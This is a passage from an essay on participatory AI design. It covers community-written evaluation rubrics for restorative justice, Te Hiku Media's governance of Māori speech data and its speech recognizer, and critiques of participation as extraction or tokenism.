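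The study can't show how much the model's vocabulary influenced what participants said. To find out, researchers could ask people to describe an experience in their own words, then have some discuss it with Queerbot and others with one another. Asking everyone to describe it again a few weeks later would show which words they had kept and where those words came from.

Researchers can influence people's vocabulary too. In the published English quotation, the asexual participant says that arguing online consumes "your hermeneutical labor". The participant may have used this academic term, or it may have come from the translation. The woman on the lesbian chat apps also learned her label from people who expected her to pick a category, so leaving out the AI wouldn't remove outside influence, but that influence would come from people who shared her experience and with whom she could argue.

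Participants wanted the community to control Queerbot's collection, partly to keep hostile people from adding to it. Chen and colleagues list community governance among their design goals, and participants did supply material. But the paper doesn't describe how members would decide what to add or remove, and Google still controls the underlying model.

### Learning the parole board's language

People sometimes want a tool that uses an institution's terms instead of their own. *How Formerly Incarcerated People Envision Technologies for Prison Parole* (2026) reports that participants wanted help documenting, in terms a parole board would recognize, how they had changed. They also wanted parole concepts explained in culturally familiar language. They saw such tools as a way to get through the system rather than dismantle it.

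This wish is sensible because the board decides whether someone goes home. In Clanchy's terms, the board is a gatekeeper, and the tool would help applicants satisfy it without changing what it is willing to understand. Some of Queerbot's users similarly wanted to sound rational and well informed, and one wanted the chatbot to find gaps in an argument before opponents did. Another disagreed about tone, saying that a reply "doesn't have to be friendly to be educational".

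### A test based on restorative justice

By contrast, the restorative justice practitioners wanted a model that would avoid the language of punishment. Restorative justice aims to repair the harm someone has caused instead of punishing them. Transformative justice also looks at the wider conditions that led to the harm, including oppression. Practitioners of both often hold "circles" that bring together the people who suffered harm and those who caused it. According to the Jackson School of International Studies, in most such processes people tell their stories and work towards accountability and repair with trained facilitators. It gives the example of Collective Justice, a Seattle organization whose programmes include circles for prisoners and for survivors of violence.

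In *AI for Abolition?*, Wang, Epps and colleagues (2025) interviewed nine restorative justice practitioners in the United States with almost 100 years of experience between them. Six of them later met the researchers to check the interview findings and imagine how technology might help them mediate a conflict. From this work the researchers derived six principles and twelve questions for judging a model's answers.

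| Principle | What the questions ask about the answer |
|---|---|
| Violence creates more violence | Does it suggest non-violent actions and avoid imposing requirements on people? Does it avoid words such as "punishment", "shame" and "should"? |
| Harm depends on context and social position | Does it consider race, gender and unequal power? Does it use inclusive language and avoid stereotypes? |
| What people do to others, they do to themselves | Does it recognize that everyone involved is connected? |
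| People need one another to be accountable | Does it assume that everyone can take responsibility for their actions? |
| Practitioners can't spread what they don't practise | Does it encourage practitioners to notice their own stress, biases and limits, and to rely on their community? |
| Laws and rules can be obstacles | Does it recognize when courts or university offices make harm worse, and explore alternatives? Does it explain where existing institutions fall short? |

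The researchers wrote the questions, but the practitioners had a chance to correct the values behind them. It is less clear whether the practitioners also checked the final wording.

Wang and colleagues don't publish any sample answers, but an invented one can illustrate the test. Suppose a practitioner asks for an agenda for a meeting between two students, one of whom stole the other's laptop. The model suggests that the thief apologize, the two students agree on a fair punishment, and the practitioner report any further theft to the university. This answer is polite, clear and practical, so it would probably pass an ordinary test of helpfulness and safety. It would score lower on the practitioners' test because it requires an apology, talks about punishment, doesn't consider whether the university might make things worse, and doesn't prompt the practitioner to think about their own biases.

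The paper contains no results. The plan was to give each prompt ten times to GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a system called Change Agent. The same prompts and questions would work on the newer models that have since replaced the first three.

### What the twelve questions could miss

Some of the questions are easy to satisfy superficially. A model could replace "guys" with "folks", one of the paper's examples, and avoid the word "punishment" while still pressuring someone to apologize. It could also lose points for telling a person in danger that they "need to" leave the house tonight. STELA's rules had similar problems.

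In *Sympathy for the Robots*, Adler (2026), who works at the Center for Justice Innovation, argues that skilled helpers routinely depart from their written methods. For example, someone teaching a course for people who have left prison might skip the lessons on workplace conflict after learning that a participant is sleeping in a car. Adler cites studies in which therapy went better when therapists departed further from the manual to suit the client. Much of this skill never gets written down, so a list of twelve questions can't be expected to contain it.

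The planned procedure partly allows for this. Annotators would rate two answers on every question, highlight the passages that support each rating, and pick the answer they prefer overall. An experienced practitioner could prefer an answer that scores badly on the list. If that happened often, it would show that the list was missing something, and the highlighted passages might show what. The usefulness of this check depends on who the annotators are. Wang and colleagues plan to recruit annotators who specialize in social justice, and to measure their reliability by how well they match "domain experts". They don't say whether the practitioners they interviewed would be among those experts.

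Adler also expects that chatbots will treat problems such as insomnia or panic after prison as symptoms of a disorder, when the cause may be homelessness or separation from one's children. A chatbot could give medically sound advice about sleep habits and anxiety without asking where the person is sleeping. Adler wants tools for these users to ask early about housing, food, benefits and family. The Second Life group's constitution partly conflicts with this advice, because it asked for knowledge of post-incarceration syndrome, which is itself a diagnosis of sorts. Prison is part of that diagnosis, though, so a chatbot could use the term and still ask about housing, and a test written by former prisoners might reward both.

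### Writing the test or writing the rule

To test a commercial model, a community usually needs only access to the model and people to judge its answers, whereas putting a rule into the model requires the developer's cooperation. The community can change its test questions when its views change, run them again on each new release, and keep them private so developers can't train on them. In these respects, practitioners could have more lasting control over a test than STELA's participants had over their rules.

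But a developer can ignore a low score, and a test can't give a model a concept it lacks. A test has the most influence when the people who run it also choose which model to use. Wang and colleagues intend to use theirs this way, picking the simplest and most accessible model that meets the practitioners' needs. They also plan to test a chatbot with its own constitution and one that searches a custom collection of documents, either of which the practitioners could use if no commercial model does well.

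This doesn't reach people who choose a chatbot for themselves. At a meeting Adler describes, a New York restorative justice practitioner said that survivors of sexual violence often come to her after talking to a chatbot for days or weeks. By then the chatbot may already have influenced how they describe what happened. The practitioners' test could show that a popular chatbot handles such conversations badly, but only if they add prompts written from a survivor's point of view, since the planned prompts cover practitioners' own work.

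### Keeping AI away from the people in conflict

The practitioners mostly wanted help with administration: agendas, educational material, background research, records and statistics. They also wanted to talk through difficult sessions afterwards. One explained that funders would eventually ask how many people the practitioners had helped and how much they had reduced reoffending. Like the people seeking parole, this practitioner needed to satisfy someone who measured success differently.

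Wang and colleagues note that none of these uses has the AI interact with participants in a restorative process. But the list includes transcribing sessions and analysing their tone, and one practitioner imagined an AI listening to a meeting and suggesting questions. Participants would then speak in front of a recording system, even if it never addressed them. Someone might be less willing to admit hurting another person if a transcript could end up in court. The twelve questions cover only what the model writes, so an evaluation based on them would miss this harm.

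AI4Abolition, an organization that Epps leads, has advertised a more ambitious platform called REPaiR. MovingWorlds' *AI4Abolition* profile says it is meant to facilitate transformative justice dialogues as a "scalable alternative" to the criminal justice system. Data for Black Lives describes a related project, JusticeGPT, for resolving conflicts among young people of colour who have had contact with that system. Both descriptions may predate the interviews, so the plans could have changed in response. If they haven't, the organization would be building a tool for the part of the work that practitioners reserved for themselves.

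Neither the Taiwan paper nor the restorative justice paper reports a participant who wanted no system at all, but this is weak evidence of support because people who object to AI may not volunteer to help design it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge widespread distrust of AI in marginalized communities, but one of their starting questions was what would have to change for practitioners to feel comfortable using it, which assumes that some change could make them comfortable. Researchers who treated refusal as a form of control would also ask whether to build the system, and would be prepared to stop if the answer was no.

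## Te Hiku Media and the objection that participation is extraction

Te Hiku Media is a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, owned collectively by five local tribes, or iwi. It now also develops software that transcribes speech in te reo Māori, the Māori language. Its staff decide what to build, and they have turned down companies that wanted to make money from their data. Most participants in the other projects had no such power, so Te Hiku is a good test of whether control protects a community from extraction, the taking of its knowledge or labour mainly for others' benefit.

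### Building the speech recognizer

From the late 19th century, official policy in New Zealand pushed English at the expense of Māori. *Fit for our purpose, not yours* (Duncan, Leoni and colleagues, 2024) reports that by 2024 only about 71,000 people, 1.5% of the population, spoke Māori fluently. Te Hiku Media went on air in 1990 and recorded many interviews with elders who had grown up with the language. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* (Te Hiku Media, 2022) explains that staff wanted to transcribe this archive but found the work too slow by hand. In 2018 they won a grant to teach computers the language.

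Te Hiku first needed speech with matching text, so it asked Māori speakers to record short phrases. MIT Technology Review's *A new vision of artificial intelligence for the people* (2022) reports that roughly 2,500 people made about 200,000 recordings in ten days, totalling 310 hours of speech. That is about seven minutes per person. Te Hiku had promised to act as guardian of the recordings and told the speakers that "you still own your audio".

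The first model learned from nearly 400 hours of such recordings. *Solving Failure Modes in the Creation of Trustworthy Language Technologies* (Leoni, Steven and colleagues, 2024) reports that the training data later grew to about 5,000 hours. Some of that data is English because Te Hiku decided to make the model bilingual, and one addition alone brought in 930 hours of English.

Te Hiku measures progress by the word error rate, which is

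WER = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words actually spoken.

The model's word error rate fell from 27% to 10%, so it now makes about one mistake in every ten words. Articles about Te Hiku usually give the model's accuracy as 92% for Māori. *Māori text to speech model spurns Big Tech's values* (2026), which Telkom University reprinted from IEEE Spectrum, also reports 82% for speech that mixes Māori and English. Outsiders can't repeat the test because Te Hiku keeps the test recordings private.

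### Whose Māori the model learned

Te Hiku wrote no principles about how an AI system should behave. The closest it came was a set of transcription guidelines, written by its own language experts, that cover spelling, numbers and where one utterance ends and the next begins. The recordings matter far more than the guidelines because whoever holds the recordings decides what anyone can train on them.

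But a speech recognizer also reflects a view of what counts as proper speech. In the far north, native speakers commonly pronounce "wh" as "h", so *whakarongo* (to listen) sounds like "hakarongo". One new version of the model had a lower error rate than its predecessor but mishandled this pronunciation, transcribing *whakamua* (forward) as "haka mua", which means nothing. Leoni and colleagues suspect that the added English had taught the model to write every "h" sound as "h".

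The language experts considered this unacceptable regardless of the error rate, and Te Hiku held the model back. Its engineers then added about 90 hours of the crowd's recordings, with their regional accents, and more than 500 hours of synthetic speech that switched between the two languages. These additions solved the problem and lowered the error rate further. The experts effectively had a veto over release. In Chicago, the young advisers could correct how others applied the labels, but there is no evidence that they could stop a classifier.

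Te Hiku also built its own test, Te Taumata, because the usual one, FLEURS, suited it poorly. FLEURS consists of Wikipedia sentences that translators put into about a hundred languages and speakers then read aloud. The Māori translator rendered the "heavy" in "heavy traffic" as *taumaha*, which describes something physically or emotionally heavy. Duncan and colleagues compare the two tests as follows.

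| | Te Taumata | FLEURS (Māori part) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 4,835 | 1,211 |
| Different sentences | 4,588 | 421 |
| Different words | 6,402 | 2,033 |
| Speakers | 37 | 4 |

Two of the four FLEURS speakers pronounced Māori poorly. Te Hiku gave most weight to the part of its own test that used four native speakers born before 1930, who had learned the language at home with little influence from English. As the model got better at recognizing their speech, it got worse on FLEURS, so a developer who relied on FLEURS would have concluded that the model was getting worse overall.

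These elders talk about their upbringing, going to war, and forgotten plants that people once used for pain. If the software transcribes their speech wrongly, people searching the archive won't find what the elders knew. About 84% of the five tribes' members live outside the region, so an online archive may be the only way many of them will hear the elders.

### Is leaving out a language a hermeneutical injustice?

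*Invisible Languages of the LLM Universe* (Khanna and Li, 2025) scores 7,613 languages on their online presence and their vitality, which combines the number of native speakers with how well the language passes between generations. Javanese has more than 69 million speakers but a minimal digital presence, while Icelandic has about 320,000 speakers and a large one. The paper calls languages like Javanese "invisible giants" and counts about 2,000 of them. It describes them as having millions of speakers, but a language needs only above-median vitality to qualify, so many of the 2,000 are probably much smaller.

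One of their examples of hermeneutical injustice is a model whose isiZulu training data has no words for dinosaurs or evolution. Such a model would be little use to a science teacher, but Fricker was writing about people who can't make their own important experiences understood, not about gaps in scientific vocabulary. A better fit is the example of asylum seekers, who may have to explain themselves to officials through machine translation that doesn't handle their language well. They have the words they need, so this is a failure of uptake, and it happens at the kind of gate that worries Clanchy.

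The elders' recordings show that a community can also be harmed by losing access to its own concepts when the technology that stores and searches its speech can't interpret it. Better data and the community's permission to use it would both help. The extraction objection concerns what happens after the community gives permission.

### The objection

According to the objection, a project can convert a community's concepts faithfully and still wrong the people who took part. Participants supply recordings, explanations or judgements that the developer couldn't have produced, but the developer owns the resulting product and decides who can use it and at what price. Khanna and Li describe this pattern for languages, where institutions mostly in richer countries take data from communities in poorer ones, build models with it, and sell the tools back to them. Faithful conversion may make matters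 worse, since it adds value to a product the community doesn't own.

In 2016, the philosopher Nora Berenstain described a related wrong, epistemic exploitation, in which privileged people compel marginalized people to educate them about oppression. The work is tiring and usually unpaid, and the people who demand it often don't regard it as work. They also tend to doubt the answers, which creates more work. But someone who refuses may look hostile or seem to have no case. The asexual participant in the Taiwan study who was tired of giving "free lessons" described something very similar.

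A workshop invitation is easier to decline than a demand from a colleague, so Berenstain's account doesn't automatically apply to AI projects. It applies most clearly when a harmful system will be deployed whether or not people participate, and explaining themselves is their only chance to improve it.

Residents of Lombardijen, a poor neighbourhood in the south of Rotterdam, seem to have felt this way. Van Iersel, Storbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Researched and Under-Resourced*, worked there for a year and a half on AI and public safety. Earlier researchers had collected data and disappeared, which critics call "drive-by" research. Many residents said they could form a stronger ethical view of AI-powered cameras but saw no point, because the cameras would arrive whatever they thought.

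The researchers therefore began by helping. They picked up litter, baked cakes and walked with the neighbourhood watch before collecting any data. Later they held workshops where residents used their own photographs and ChatGPT to create images of an ideal Lombardijen, many of which looked American. People came back for later events and agreed to interviews, which suggests that the help had earned some trust. But van Iersel and colleagues concede that the help also served their research, and that the project brought no effective change. One resident predicted that it would end as another report in a drawer at city hall, and said the money spent on the researchers' salaries would have done more good if it had gone directly to the neighbourhood.

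### Pay and credit

Another Rotterdam resident left a session early, saying "you are paid for this time, but I am not". The researchers had offered food and practical help but no money, and they now consider payment a justifiable minimum. Payment addresses the most obvious unfairness in Berenstain's account, but not the pressure to explain or the doubt that follows, and it doesn't give people a share of what they help to make. STELA paid its participants well, but they couldn't revise the rules.

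People can be paid for their data and still own what is made from it, if the buyer doesn't claim the product. At the University of Waikato, Te Taka Keegan and Kingsley Eng built a synthetic voice for the Waikato-Maniapoto dialect from less than eight hours of recordings of the translator Ngaringi Katipa. They paid her from a Google grant with no conditions. Under ordinary intellectual property rules, Keegan says, the voice belongs to Katipa, but from a Māori perspective it belongs to the collective because her ancestors passed it down to her. Instead of publishing the model, Keegan is discussing with Katipa's three tribes how they could become its guardians.

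Co-authorship gives contributors credit and some influence over what a paper says about them. Uli's annotators received it, and it is easy for researchers to offer because academics value it themselves. In Rotterdam, however, the researchers' local contacts told them that residents would rather have a free lunch, help with their projects or some influence on the council. Co-authors also can't control what readers do with a paper. Van Iersel and colleagues cite an earlier observation that a news search for another Dutch neighbourhood, Moerwijk, brought up rat plagues and "rats as big as cats". Academic findings can give a place the same kind of reputation, and residents have to live with it even if they co-authored the paper.

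Te Hiku's staff write their own papers, but their influence comes from their jobs. They collect and label the data, train the models and decide when to release them. When Leoni and colleagues described the project, nine of its eleven workers were Indigenous.

### What the licence can and can't do

Te Hiku describes its role as *kaitiakitanga*, or guardianship, of the recordings. A guardian looks after a recording on behalf of the people it came from, including their ancestors and descendants, and can't sell it as an owner could. Under the Kaitiakitanga License, users of the data must respect those people, and any benefit must go back to the source. The licence also bars using the tools for discrimination or surveillance, according to The Spinoff's *Reclaiming the future*. Te Hiku doesn't publish the data openly, and its staff consider each request for access according to Māori custom.

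Te Hiku Media's *Kaitiakitanga License* for its transcription service applies the same idea to customers. The person or group that submits a recording remains its guardian and decides whether Te Hiku can use it to improve the software. Guardianship can conflict with personal ownership, though. Te Hiku told its original contributors that they still owned their audio, and one of them might want to sell recordings that others consider a collective treasure.

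Te Hiku doesn't share all its data, though many programmers would ask why, since open data helps anyone who wants to build a tool. Te Hiku says most Māori lack the resources to benefit from open technology, so outside companies would gain most. It argues in the licence that by publishing its data, "we further allow ourselves to be colonised digitally".

The licence works on people who ask for access but does much less about people who never ask. In September 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model trained on 680,000 hours of recordings scraped from the web, of which 1,381 hours were in Māori. That is about 0.2% of the total, but more than three times what Te Hiku's first model had. In a blog post responding to the release, *OpenAI's Whisper is another case study in Colonisation* (Mahelona, Leoni and colleagues, 2023), four members of Te Hiku's project asked where the Indigenous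 data came from and "who gave them the right to create a derived work" (quoted in Willison, 2023). OpenAI hasn't published the recordings, so Te Hiku can't easily find out whether any of its own were among them.

A request on the model-sharing site Hugging Face shows how little anyone could do afterwards. In *Māori language governance & removal*, the user mmitchell proposed consulting Māori and retraining Whisper without their language. Another user, Sanchit Gandhi, replied that only OpenAI had the data and could retrain the model. As a workaround, he suggested that anyone running Whisper could set the probability of Māori to zero when the model predicts which language is being spoken, so that it never transcribes speech as Māori.

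This would hide what Whisper learned without removing it. Everyone who runs a copy would have to choose the setting, and Whisper would then treat a Māori speaker's words as some other language. The community would get no benefit from the recordings, and the taking would not be undone.

The people whose voices were in the data also had no obvious claim to money. Michael Running Wolf, a Native American AI ethicist, says in Context's article *Indigenous groups in NZ, US fear colonisation as AI learns their languages* that companies have no legal obligation to compensate communities for their data. Sloane and colleagues call such use of people's data without payment or consent "participation as work". Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) exclude it from their review of participatory methods in *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models* because earlier research had shown it to be extractive.

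### Data sovereignty costs money

Indigenous data sovereignty is the claim that Indigenous peoples should govern data about them or from them under their own laws and customs. Article 31 of the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples gives the claim some support by recognizing their right to control their traditional knowledge and the intellectual property in it. In practice, governing data requires somewhere to keep it. Te Hiku points out that people who upload recordings to Google's services give Google the right to make derivative works from them, which could include training models. Te Hiku therefore built its own platforms for storing and streaming content.

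Keeping its recordings off the open web protects Te Hiku more than a licence could, because companies can't easily scrape them. But few communities could afford to do the same. Mahelona (2022), in *Sovereignty for Under Resourced Languages*, put the project's funding at $15 million. Some of the money for speech research came from a Māori claim to radio spectrum under the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown. The government has also funded Te Hiku's Papa Reo project for seven years from 2020, so the grant should run out around 2027. Te Hiku relies on the state for much of its money, even though it doesn't need permission from technology companies.

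Smaller tools cost less than large language models. The Waikato voice runs offline on an ordinary machine with open-source software, and a New Zealand company is hosting it free for a year. According to a University of Waikato report, Meta used 16,000 specialized processors to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, and training a large language model from scratch is beyond most researchers.

Custody also does not settle who speaks for the community. Te Hiku's test favours the Māori spoken in the far north, as Duncan and colleagues acknowledge. Keegan wants each tribe to have its own language model eventually, because a single Māori model would blur the differences between dialects. Both arrangements would be Māori-led, but the same speaker's data could have a different guardian under each.

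### The right to refuse

Te Hiku has turned down offers from several companies that wanted to commercialize its data. Its chief executive, Peter-Lucas Jones, told Context that it is up to Māori to decide whether Apple's voice assistant Siri should speak their language.

Māori don't all agree about that, or about the kind of work Te Hiku does. In *Can te reo Māori be digitally colonised?*, the Māori ethicist Karaitiana Taiuru holds that voice recognition of the language is colonisation and commercialisation no matter who builds it. He believes that traditional stories warn against recording the voice, and that this is why learned elders avoided it. He also criticises Māori who charge for an online dictionary or keep newly coined words to themselves. Speakers who share his view can decline to contribute to Te Hiku's archive, but other speakers can still teach a machine their shared language.

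Refusal is also less effective once a language is online. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity now write fluent Māori in the standard form used in schools and on television, according to the Telkom University article. They learned it from text and audio that companies had scraped without permission. Keegan says, "We don't own the output". Te Hiku's refusals kept its recordings out of other companies' products, but those companies' models still learned Māori from other sources.

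### What withholding costs

Te Hiku's critics could say that its policy helps cause the problem it complains about. Jones said that OpenAI's and Google's tools pronounced Māori so badly that no proficient speakers could have been involved in making them (Scoop 2024). If the best recordings stay private, those companies will train on worse ones, and learners, including some who have never heard of Te Hiku, may pick up the mistakes. OpenAI also can't run Te Taumata to find out which dialects Whisper gets wrong.

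Te Hiku itself recognizes the danger of withholding too much. *He reo tuku iho, he reo ora* warns that people who hide knowledge to prevent exploitation may also keep it from their own community, so that nobody passes it on. The Rotterdam researchers similarly concluded about their own work that leaving an exhausted neighbourhood alone can add to its neglect.

The criticism is much weaker for written Māori now that the chatbots are fluent. It is stronger for pronunciation and dialects, which a model can't learn well from standard text. This also gives communities bargaining power, because companies that want good regional speech will find it hard to get elsewhere.

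Google recently negotiated a much smaller arrangement with Te Taura Whiri i te Reo Māori, the Māori Language Commission. Together they made a Google Maps voice that pronounces Māori place names properly, which Google announced in July 2026. *Te reo Māori pronunciation to be improved on Google Maps* (Te Ao Māori News, 2026) reports that the commission will be the first guardian of the list of Māori words and that a wider group will take over later. The voice covers only cities and towns so far, and people can report mistakes through the commission's website. The article doesn't specify what the commission could do if Google used the words for something else, and the speech model is still Google's. But the deal shows that a community body can help a large company pronounce its language without giving up custody of everything it knows.

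Te Hiku isn't entirely closed to outside researchers. Duncan and colleagues say that other researchers on Māori speech recognition contact them to share tools and benchmarks. Te Hiku is also working with the University of Auckland on a pronunciation tool that received $1 million in 2025 (University of Auckland, *AI tool to improve te reo Māori pronunciation gets $1m boost*, 2025).

Refusing would do more harm to speakers of a language that has neither fluent chatbots nor an organization like Te Hiku, because they might be left with no usable speech software. Te Hiku's answer is to make Papa Reo a platform on which smaller Indigenous communities can build their own speech tools and keep control of their data (Indigenous Business Review's *Teaching the machines to speak*). Whether those communities can afford to keep using it will depend partly on what replaces the government grant.

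## The objection that participation is tokenism

Tokenism is about who makes the decisions in a project, whereas extraction is about who benefits. Participants can be well paid and fully credited but still unable to change anything important about the system, and critics say this is roughly the situation in most participatory AI projects.

Many of these critics start from *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, Arnstein's 1969 article about public planning. It ranks the ways officials involve citizens by how much power the citizens get.

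| Rung | Group | What citizens can do |
|---|---|---|
| 8. Citizen control | Citizen power | Manage the programme themselves |
| 7. Delegated power | Citizen power | Hold most of the decision-making seats |
| 6. Partnership | Citizen power | Negotiate trade-offs with those in power |
| 5. Placation | Tokenism | Advise, while those in power decide |
| 4. Consultation | Tokenism | Give opinions that officials may ignore |
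| 3. Informing | Tokenism | Learn about plans, often too late to affect them |
| 2. Therapy | Nonparticipation | Nothing; officials try to change citizens' attitudes |
| 1. Manipulation | Nonparticipation | Nothing; officials want a show of support |

According to the extracts in Connection Newspapers' *A Ladder of Citizen Participation*, consultation can be a legitimate step towards something better, but on its own it is a "sham" because nothing assures people that their concerns will count. Arnstein argued that participation without a redistribution of power is "an empty and frustrating process for the powerless" and lets those in power claim they considered every side.

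In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020), Sloane, Moss and colleagues warned AI researchers against "participation-washing", which they had seen in fields from international development to architecture. They distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice. Work includes labelling images for pay and using Google Maps, which predicts traffic from people's movements, often without their knowledge. Consultation means short projects such as workshops. These can become merely for show, as when a city requires a workshop before it approves a building project and the planners hold one but don't use what they hear. Justice requires a long partnership that benefits both sides.

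By this classification, rating posts for ModelCitizens counts as work and STELA's focus groups count as consultation. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can offer participation as justice. A company profits by taking a product to many places at little extra cost, but it would have to build a new partnership in each one.

### What researchers found in practice

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Yang and colleagues (2023) examined 80 research papers on AI projects that used participatory methods. All 80 projects let participants shape the user interface, for example how the system explains its results, but few let them shape much else.

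| What participants could do | Projects, out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Shape the user interface | 80 |
| Take part more than once | 18 |
| Help shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Influence the model itself | 8 |
| Stay involved throughout the project | 3 |
| Rule out using AI | 0 |

The zero arises partly because Delgado and colleagues included only papers about designing an AI system. A project whose participants had talked the researchers out of using AI would probably not have qualified. The other figures are harder to explain this way. In 74 of the projects, the project leaders also chose who took part.

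Delgado and colleagues interviewed 12 people who wrote these papers, many of whom had wanted to give participants more power but lacked the time or money. One admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was still better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues reply that it can be worse than nothing if it exploits people or takes the place of something more meaningful.

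Two hours may still be enough to explain a concept to a developer. The Second Life group's rule about calling a lawyer before a parole officer, for example, fits in one sentence. A short consultation that is tokenistic by Arnstein's standard can therefore still improve a system, but it can't ensure that the developer adopts the concept or that the community can correct a bad translation of it.

The main evidence on companies comes from *Going public* (Groves, Peppin and colleagues, 2023), which draws on interviews with nine practitioners from commercial AI labs and three outside experts. It reports that separate teams tried participation piecemeal, with little coordination, and that these efforts gave participants no power to decide and had little lasting effect on the labs. Participation was expensive, and companies had no incentive to be open about what they did. Practitioners worried about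 exploiting people, and interviewees found it hard to plan participation without knowing where people would use a system.

The sample is small, and the interviews ended in January 2023, before Anthropic and OpenAI held their public consultations. But Groves and colleagues chose interviewees partly for their demonstrated interest in participatory or responsible AI, so the average lab was probably doing even less.

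Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024), in *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, looked for better examples by interviewing 18 "participation brokers", who recruit participants and turn their contributions into inputs for an AI system. Other researchers had recognized many of the brokers' projects for working closely with participants, but the brokers had started most of the projects themselves and kept the power to decide which categories the data would use.

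The interviews help explain why this happens. Participants wanted to talk about their problems, but the software required labels in a fixed format, and some became frustrated as the conversation narrowed to fit it. Many also found it hard to discuss machine learning in the abstract, so brokers showed them a working model. This helped them imagine uses for the technology, but it could also make the decision to use it seem settled.

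Participants had more control in some projects in Africa and South Asia, where they tested the finished models and judged whether the models were good enough to use. This resembles the veto that Te Hiku's language experts held. But Cooper and Zafiroglu interviewed only brokers, and the participants might have described their own power differently.

There is little sign of improvement since then. Lupetti, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Participatory AI & Social Justice*, still describe participation as mostly short-term and consultative, but rely largely on the earlier studies and report no new survey.

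*AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (Mushkani, 2026) describes how participants can lose influence even in a much longer project. Over two years, 30 community organizations helped adapt an image generator to depict more inclusive public spaces. Participants proposed 634 concepts, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including comfort, safety and accessibility. The project then collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images, and used majority votes to turn judgements on several criteria into a single preferred image. People chose the adapted model's images over the original's more often than the reverse, although many comparisons had no winner.

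Mushkani, who also worked on that project, worries about systems that let people challenge outputs but not the categories behind them. Reducing 634 concepts to six isn't tokenism in itself, since the reduction took place in workshops and it's hard to train a model on 634 separate goals. Whether the participants could later reopen the list matters more, and Mushkani found only partial evidence about who controls such revisions.

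### Why a general-purpose model is harder to influence

Even a company that wanted to share power would have trouble doing so with a general-purpose model. In older projects, developers knew what the system was for and roughly who would use it. A model like GPT-4 has no single community of users, so each group competes with many others for one developer's attention. Suresh and colleagues call the resulting limit on any community's influence the "participatory ceiling".

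They give the example of a high-school teacher who is asked whether it is more important for a chatbot to be respectful or to convey clear intentions. The teacher has little basis for an answer, but could say a lot about the risks of a particular tutoring tool in a particular classroom. Rules meant to cover every situation therefore make poor use of what people know about their own lives.

Suresh and colleagues also blame the companies' incentives. A company that isn't legally liable for what others do with its model has less reason to work with the people it might harm, and a community advisory board could criticize the company in public. But changing who owns the model wouldn't remove the ceiling on participation, because a university or an open-source project would also have to build one model for everyone.

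They propose a middle layer, the "subfloor", between the general-purpose model (the "foundation") and the individual application (the "surface"). Each subfloor would serve one field, such as medicine or journalism, and would ideally belong to non-profits, unions, local governments or community organizations. It could include adapted models, shared data, tests and rules for use.

One of their hypothetical cases is software that listens to medical appointments and writes the doctor's notes. It would work like this:

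1. Patient organizations collect speech in the dialects and accents of their communities. They also identify risks to test for, with Black midwives, for instance, advising on maternal health.
2. The organizations pool the data to adapt a speech model, which they test regularly for those risks.
3. Each clinic decides with its patients and staff whether to use the software at all. If it does, it adds checks for its own patients without having to repeat the shared work.

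A middle layer could also put pressure on the company that makes the base model. In another hypothetical case, a journalists' union gathers its members' work into a licensed dataset and demands payment from AI developers. One journalist has little bargaining power, but a union whose members produce a large share of the news might have quite a lot.

This is a sensible way to let people make decisions they know something about. It also fits Te Hiku's plan to share its Papa Reo platform with smaller Indigenous communities. But Suresh and colleagues have not tried the middle layer, and they acknowledge several problems. An adapted model inherits faults from its base model, and responsibility for harm is harder to assign when three organizations have shaped a product. A middle layer for something as broad as the English language would recreate the original difficulty. Communities would also have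 to find the time to run a middle layer.

### Who speaks for a community?

Moving decisions closer to a community doesn't settle which of its members make them. A patient organization's board might know very little about its poorest patients.

The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò criticizes deferring to whichever members of a marginalized group are already in the room. Schools, jobs and connections largely determine who gets there, so those people are often better off than the rest of their group. Deferring to them may feel like justice while doing nothing for those who were never invited. Táíwò would rather judge efforts by whether they change people's conditions. He gives the example of Flint, where residents who needed the lead out of their water worked with scientists who could test it.

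AI projects are especially open to this criticism because of how they recruit. The brokers in Cooper and Zafiroglu's study relied heavily on organizations they already knew. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022) note in *Power to the People?* that invitations typically miss the worst-off, including people who can't read well, have no spare time or don't belong to the right networks. They add that the word "community" can hide differences in power.

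Class, caste and gender can each divide a group that looks united to outsiders. A panel of women from dominant castes could agree completely on a definition of gendered abuse and still miss the insults that Dalit women face. Uli recruited Dalit annotators, but a majority vote could override them, and most of its annotators lived in large cities. The Chicago project began with a teenage girl's tweets, but the first people to interpret tweets for it were two young men.

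Some projects don't involve the affected group at all. Delgado and colleagues found researchers using actors to play patients, teachers to speak for children, and technology company employees to represent people of similar backgrounds. One interviewee conceded that such employees might be "strange in different ways". Other projects had people train a model of their preferences, which then voted for them. In one of these, people who first wanted resources near their own homes came to care about poverty elsewhere as they worked through the choices. A model trained on their first answers would have kept voting based on views they no longer held.

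### What defenders of participation say

Birhane and colleagues accept much of the criticism. They trace one form of participation to British colonial rule in Africa in the 1920s, when officials governed through local chiefs and used this arrangement to claim legitimacy. But they argue that better forms already exist. They judge a project by whether it benefits participants, gives them influence, makes its organizers question their own assumptions, and lasts long enough for its purpose.

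Their best example is Masakhane, a network for research on African languages. More than 400 people from over 20 countries joined its machine translation project. They voted on the agenda and could move between tasks such as collecting text, building models and judging translations. They produced benchmarks for translating English into 39 African languages. Because the participants ran the project, they didn't need a company's permission to influence it. However, companies can use the published results in their own products without giving anything back.

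Birhane and colleagues also count refusal as a form of participation, as when Te Hiku declines to share its recordings. They hold that participation organized by companies can't replace democratic law, especially in areas like law enforcement. Three of the paper's seven authors later worked on STELA. That project was mostly consultative even though they understood the objection well, which suggests that good intentions aren't enough to give participants decision-making power.

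Peter and Devlin want communities to own part of the model. Their example is video game characters, which studios often base on stereotypes. A community could train a small add-on that makes a general model portray its members in a way they accept, then license the add-on to studios. If the community disliked a storyline, it could revoke the licence.

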